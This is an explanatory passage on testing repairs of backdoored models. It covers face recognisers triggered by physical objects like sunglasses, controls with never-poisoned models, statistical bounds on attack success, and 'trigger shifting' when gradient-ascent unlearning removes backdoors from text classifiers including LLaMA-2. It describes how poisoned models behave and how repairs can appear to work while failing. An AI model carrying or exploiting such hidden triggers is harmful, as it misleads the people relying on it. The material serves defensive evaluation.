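With a digital trigger, a tester can separate these effects by comparing the model's outputs on the same picture before and after the trigger is stamped on it. A photograph of someone wearing sunglasses has no matching original without them. Software can paint over the sunglasses, but it has to fill in the eyes, and the details it adds may affect the model's output. A second photograph without the sunglasses will differ in expression, angle and light. It is more practical to change the model while using the same photograph.

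### Comparing models on the same photographs

The most important comparison is with a never-poisoned model, which has the same architecture and training recipe as the backdoored one but was trained only on correctly labelled data. Its answers show how often the trigger object causes mistakes without a backdoor. The table gives invented results for photographs of people in sunglasses, excluding the person whose name is the attacker's label.

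| Model | Attacker's label | Correct label | Another wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 26% | 60% | 14% |
| Backdoored, before repair | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| After repair A | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| After repair B | 4% | 38% | 58% |

Repair A has returned the model almost exactly to the state it would have been in without the attack. Repair B has a much lower attack success rate, but it has replaced most of the attacker's errors with different ones. Triggered accuracy, in the "correct label" column, shows this difference.

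Triggered accuracy needs the same reference point. Dunnett and colleagues score a repair's failure to restore correct labels as:

(clean accuracy before repair − triggered accuracy after repair) ÷ clean accuracy before repair

If clean accuracy was 98%, repair A scores (98 − 59) ÷ 98 = 0.40, which looks like a serious failure. The formula works for a small square, which hides almost nothing, but it counts any accuracy lost because sunglasses hide part of the image as a failure of the repair. Measured against the never-poisoned model's triggered accuracy, repair A falls short by only one percentage point.

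Another control is the never-poisoned model after the same repair. Retraining with pictures of sunglasses may teach any model to recognise people who wear them, so a repaired model could beat the untreated control while keeping part of its backdoor. The repair may also damage a clean model.

These controls are for researchers who compare methods in advance. A defender in the field usually lacks the clean training data needed for a never-poisoned model. Dunnett and colleagues also point out that a defender cannot measure the attack success rate or triggered accuracy after a repair, because both require triggered images. The defender can measure only the loss of clean accuracy, so tuning a repair by that alone favours methods that change the model very little.

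### Holding out objects, places and people

A repair might teach a model to ignore only the sunglasses in the retraining pictures, or only sunglasses against a particular wall. To detect this, the tester needs photographs that show the trigger with objects, places and people it did not appear with in the retraining pictures.

Wenger and colleagues used the usual random split, poisoning the training data with some photographs of each object and measuring attack success on the rest. The same ten people and the same object therefore appeared in both sets. This is reasonable for measuring an attack, since the attacker can wear the same sunglasses again. But a defender doesn't have the attacker's sunglasses, so a fair test of repair keeps them out of the retraining data and includes them in the test.

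A face recogniser can identify only people it was trained on, so holding people out for testing takes more care. The repair data can include ordinary photographs of the held-out people, but not photographs that show them with a possible trigger, whether real or edited in.

A strict split leaves few photographs for testing. Ten people, six pairs of sunglasses and four places make 240 combinations. If the repair uses six of the people, four of the pairs and two of the places, it covers 48 combinations. Only 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations have a new person, new sunglasses and a new place. The other 176 share a person, pair or place with the repair data, but they are still useful for finding the cause of a failure, for example by testing familiar people in new sunglasses.

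Tests should also include similar objects and other people wearing the trigger. Dao and colleagues planted a backdoor that was meant to work only when one volunteer wore a fake beard. It succeeded on 98.7% of the volunteer's test photographs with the beard, but also on 50.8% of the volunteer's photographs with similar objects and 12.5% of photographs of other people wearing the beard. For a sunglasses backdoor, the corresponding rates were 97.5%, 0.7% and 13.9%. These models had not been repaired, but the results show how many unintended activations a test with one person and one object can miss.

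The alternative triggers that Abad and colleagues found after repairs are another reason to test more than the original trigger.

### Counting pictures of the target

If a repaired model with ten equally common labels has an attack success rate of 12%, the meaning of that rate depends on whether the test includes pictures that truly belong to the attacker's label, as Wenger and colleagues' test did.

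The measured rate A combines two kinds of picture:

A = r/K + (1 − 1/K)·s

K is the number of labels, r is the share of pictures truly belonging to the target label that the model labels correctly, and s is the attack success rate on all other pictures. If K = 10, r = 1 and the success rate measured on all pictures, A, is 0.12, then s is (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ 0.9, or 2.2%. In a test with 1,000 pictures, 100 per label, 100 of the 120 apparent successes would be correct answers and only 20 errors. If the tester had left out the target's pictures, a rate of 12% would mean 108 errors in 900 pictures.

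Including the target's pictures also gives the same score of 10% to a perfect model and one that guesses at random, although their accuracies on triggered pictures are 100% and 10%. Leaving those pictures out separates the two models, with scores of 0% and 10%, but still makes random guessing look like a fairly successful repair.

### How many photographs are enough?

Photographs of real objects are expensive, so test sets are often small. If a repaired model gives the attacker's label to none of 40 photographs, its true attack success rate could still be well above zero. When the photographs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n photographs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true rate. Setting this chance to 5% gives a one-sided 95% upper bound:

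p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 40, the bound is 7.2%. An attacker with a true success rate of 7.2% would fail on all 40 photographs about once in 20 tests. The tester needs at least 59 photographs without a success to bring the bound below 5%, and at least 299 to bring it below 1%.

Photographs of the same person are rarely independent. If the 40 photographs show four people, ten times each, and the backdoor either works on a person every time or never does, the test contains only four independent results. The upper bound then rises to 53%. Most tests fall between full independence and full dependence, because angle and lighting also affect whether the backdoor works.

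The same problem limits the staged collections. Wenger and colleagues have 2,670 photographs with trigger objects, about 38 for each person and object, but only ten people. If a repair worked on all nine people other than the target, the upper bound on the share of similar people for whom it fails would still be 28%, however many photographs each person contributed. This bound also assumes that the nine are a random sample of the system's future users, but volunteers seldom are.

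A comparison with the never-poisoned model should use the individual photographs as well as the totals. Suppose that, out of 200 independent photographs, the never-poisoned model gives the attacker's label to 52 and the repaired model gives it to 54, including 46 that both models label this way. The models then differ on 14 photographs, of which 8 are errors by the repaired model alone and 6 are errors by the never-poisoned model alone. A fair coin tossed 14 times would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in five, so the result is no sign of a remaining backdoor, though it can't rule out a small one.

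### When the trigger moves to another label

Repair B in the table lowered attack success by sending most of the photographs to other wrong labels. One possible cause is trigger shifting, in which the trigger starts producing a different wrong label instead of the attacker's. *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) described this failure in text classifiers.

They found it in gradient ascent, a form of unlearning that differs from the retraining used with synthetic masks. Gradient ascent takes triggered examples with the attacker's label and changes the weights to increase the model's loss on them. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain the problem with the derivatives of the loss. For the model's scores z and probabilities p, these are:

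- p − 1 for the attacker's label
- p for every other label

Gradient ascent moves the scores in the direction of these derivatives. It lowers the score for the attacker's label and raises the score for every other label, correct or not, in proportion to that label's current probability.

A backdoored model might give a stop sign with a trigger probabilities of 0.90 for "speed limit", 0.07 for "yield" and 0.03 for "stop". Gradient ascent pushes the three scores by −0.10, +0.07 and +0.03. This raises "yield" more than twice as much as the correct answer, and the gap grows as "yield" becomes more likely. Retraining with the correct label pushes the same scores by −0.90, −0.07 and +0.97, so only "stop" rises.

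With only two labels, unlearning can only move triggered images from one label to the other. Zhao and colleagues proved that raising the loss for one label is then equivalent to training the model to predict the other. Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because the loss can grow without limit. Their method weakens the ascent as unlearning proceeds.

Chapagain and colleagues tested a different remedy, which trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They used five language models, three datasets and three kinds of trigger: rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure. To detect shifting, they added the trigger to test examples of every class, including the attacker's, and compared the model's accuracy on these examples with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. Tests with natural triggers in images need the same control.

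One result shows that attack success can be an incomplete measure of mitigation. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the attacker used sentence structure as the trigger to make the model label negative reviews as positive. The table shows the results for the language model LLaMA-2. NPO is an existing method that trains the model to avoid the backdoored answers.

| Model | Attack success | Triggered accuracy |
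|---|---|---|
| Repaired with NPO | 5.96% | 66.89% |
| Repaired by Chapagain and colleagues' method | 19.96% | 79.35% |
| Retrained on clean data | Not given | 78.99% |

NPO has by far the lower attack success rate, but its triggered accuracy is 12 percentage points below the retrained model's. The test set has almost equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. If NPO labelled about 94% of the negative ones correctly, its overall accuracy of 66.89% means it labelled only about 40% of the positive ones correctly. It therefore labelled most positive reviews with the trigger as negative, the opposite of the original attack. The results had a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points across the three training runs, so the shift was probably much stronger in some runs than in others.

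The retrained model classified 96.12% of the reviews correctly with rare words added, but only 78.99% after software had rewritten their sentences. The rewriting made the reviews harder to classify even without a backdoor, much as sunglasses make faces harder to recognise.

The new method was best in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger by the main measures of robustness. The main score is the absolute difference between the repaired model's triggered accuracy and the retrained model's, so a repaired model gets a worse score for being more accurate than the retrained model as well as for being less accurate. Reporting the direction of the difference would avoid this.

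All of this evidence comes from text, so it doesn't show whether trigger shifting happens in image models or how often a real object would cause it. Retraining on correctly labelled images with synthetic masks should be less prone to it, because each update trains the model towards the correct label. But some image repairs use gradient ascent. Dunnett and colleagues describe one, BAERASER, that increases the loss on images with synthetic triggers, and warn that this part of the objective can dominate after a few steps.

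Abdelraheem and colleagues also tried gradient ascent on CLIP, which matches images with text. With genuine triggered images, the method could remove even backdoors designed to resist repair, but it was unstable and often overshot, causing a large loss of clean accuracy. This failure differs from trigger shifting, although both come from pushing the model away from one answer without training it toward the right one.

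A tester can look for trigger shifting by counting how often the repaired model gives each wrong label to triggered photographs. If most of repair B's 58% went to one person, and the never-poisoned model seldom named that person, the trigger has probably shifted to that person. Errors spread over many people would suggest general damage instead.

### What defence papers have tested

Few published evaluations come close to meeting these conditions. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a November 2025 review, covers 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, almost all from nine leading AI and security conferences. The 2023 comparison of triggers with the same short title is a separate work.

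Most of the evidence on the defences comes from pictures that could hardly contain a realistic physical trigger. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or on CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used the larger photographs of ImageNet-1K. The digits have no scene in which someone could place an object, and a pair of sunglasses would cover only a few pixels of a 32×32 CIFAR-10 picture. Most triggers were simple, visible patches, and only one paper used a dynamically generated trigger.

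The papers also left out measurements a buyer would want. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy. About 58% considered an attacker who knows about the defence. Most did not discuss what the defence does to a model without a backdoor.

### Comparisons of repair methods

Dunnett and colleagues' 2024 survey was an earlier attempt to compare repairs under the same conditions. It tested 16 methods against eight digital attacks, using three datasets, four model architectures and three levels of poisoning. With repeated trials and different amounts of clean data, this came to 122,236 experiments.

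Most of the newer methods did little better than two baselines from 2018, Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning. No other pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning's median results overall. Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU had both lower attack success and better recovery of correct labels than plain fine-tuning, though their clean accuracy was somewhat lower. SAU retrains a model to resist image changes that cause errors in both its original and current versions. Of the methods in the survey, only SAU was introduced with measurements of triggered accuracy.

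Eight of the 18 methods discussed in the survey try to model the attacker's trigger with a synthetic one, but this had not substantially improved the recovery of correct labels. Penalising the sum of a trigger's values, which favours a few strong changes, showed no clear advantage against small patches over a penalty that favours many faint changes. The evidence for this second finding is limited, because the experiments included only one of the three methods with the first kind of penalty, Neural Cleanse, and tested it only on CIFAR-10.

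*SoK* added a newer benchmark, with more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 labels. The five attacks, all digital, were BadNets, the blended overlay, WaNet and two that use optimised patterns, AdvDoor and Narcissus. Some of the defences need control of the training process, so the benchmark covered more than repairs.

Results varied sharply by dataset. The imitation-based repair NAD did well on MNIST, cutting attack success to roughly 10–18% while keeping clean accuracy above 90%. On CIFAR-100, it had the best overall balance of the methods tested, with an average attack success rate of about 25% on convolutional networks. On ImageNet-1K, both NAD and i-BAU severely damaged clean accuracy.

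Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet-1K, keeping attack success at or below about 1% and clean accuracy between 66% and 80%. But Metasift selects clean examples before training, so it can't repair a model that has already been trained. It also did poorly on CIFAR-100, an easier dataset, where average clean accuracy was 13% or less.

The kind of trigger made little difference on MNIST but a large one on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, NAD and the training-time defence PDB cut attack success to 1% or less for local patches and overlays while keeping clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the training labels correct, was much harder to remove. Some methods suppressed it only by reducing clean accuracy to single digits. Another training-time defence offered a more usable compromise, with an attack success rate of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%.

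The benchmark also applied each defence to unpoisoned models. On CIFAR-100, their average clean accuracy after treatment was 68.3% with NAD, 39.6% with i-BAU and 3.6% with AIBD, another method for repairing trained models. The digital triggers produced the attacker's label on less than 1% of images in these models, so a test with digital triggers can omit the control that sunglasses require.

The researchers used each method's default settings, which probably understates what some defences could do with careful tuning. They also repeated one experiment ten times, using a BadNets backdoor in a CIFAR-100 model with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable across runs for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences. Results from a single repaired model can therefore be misleading even with many test photographs, so a fair test has to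 repeat the repair.
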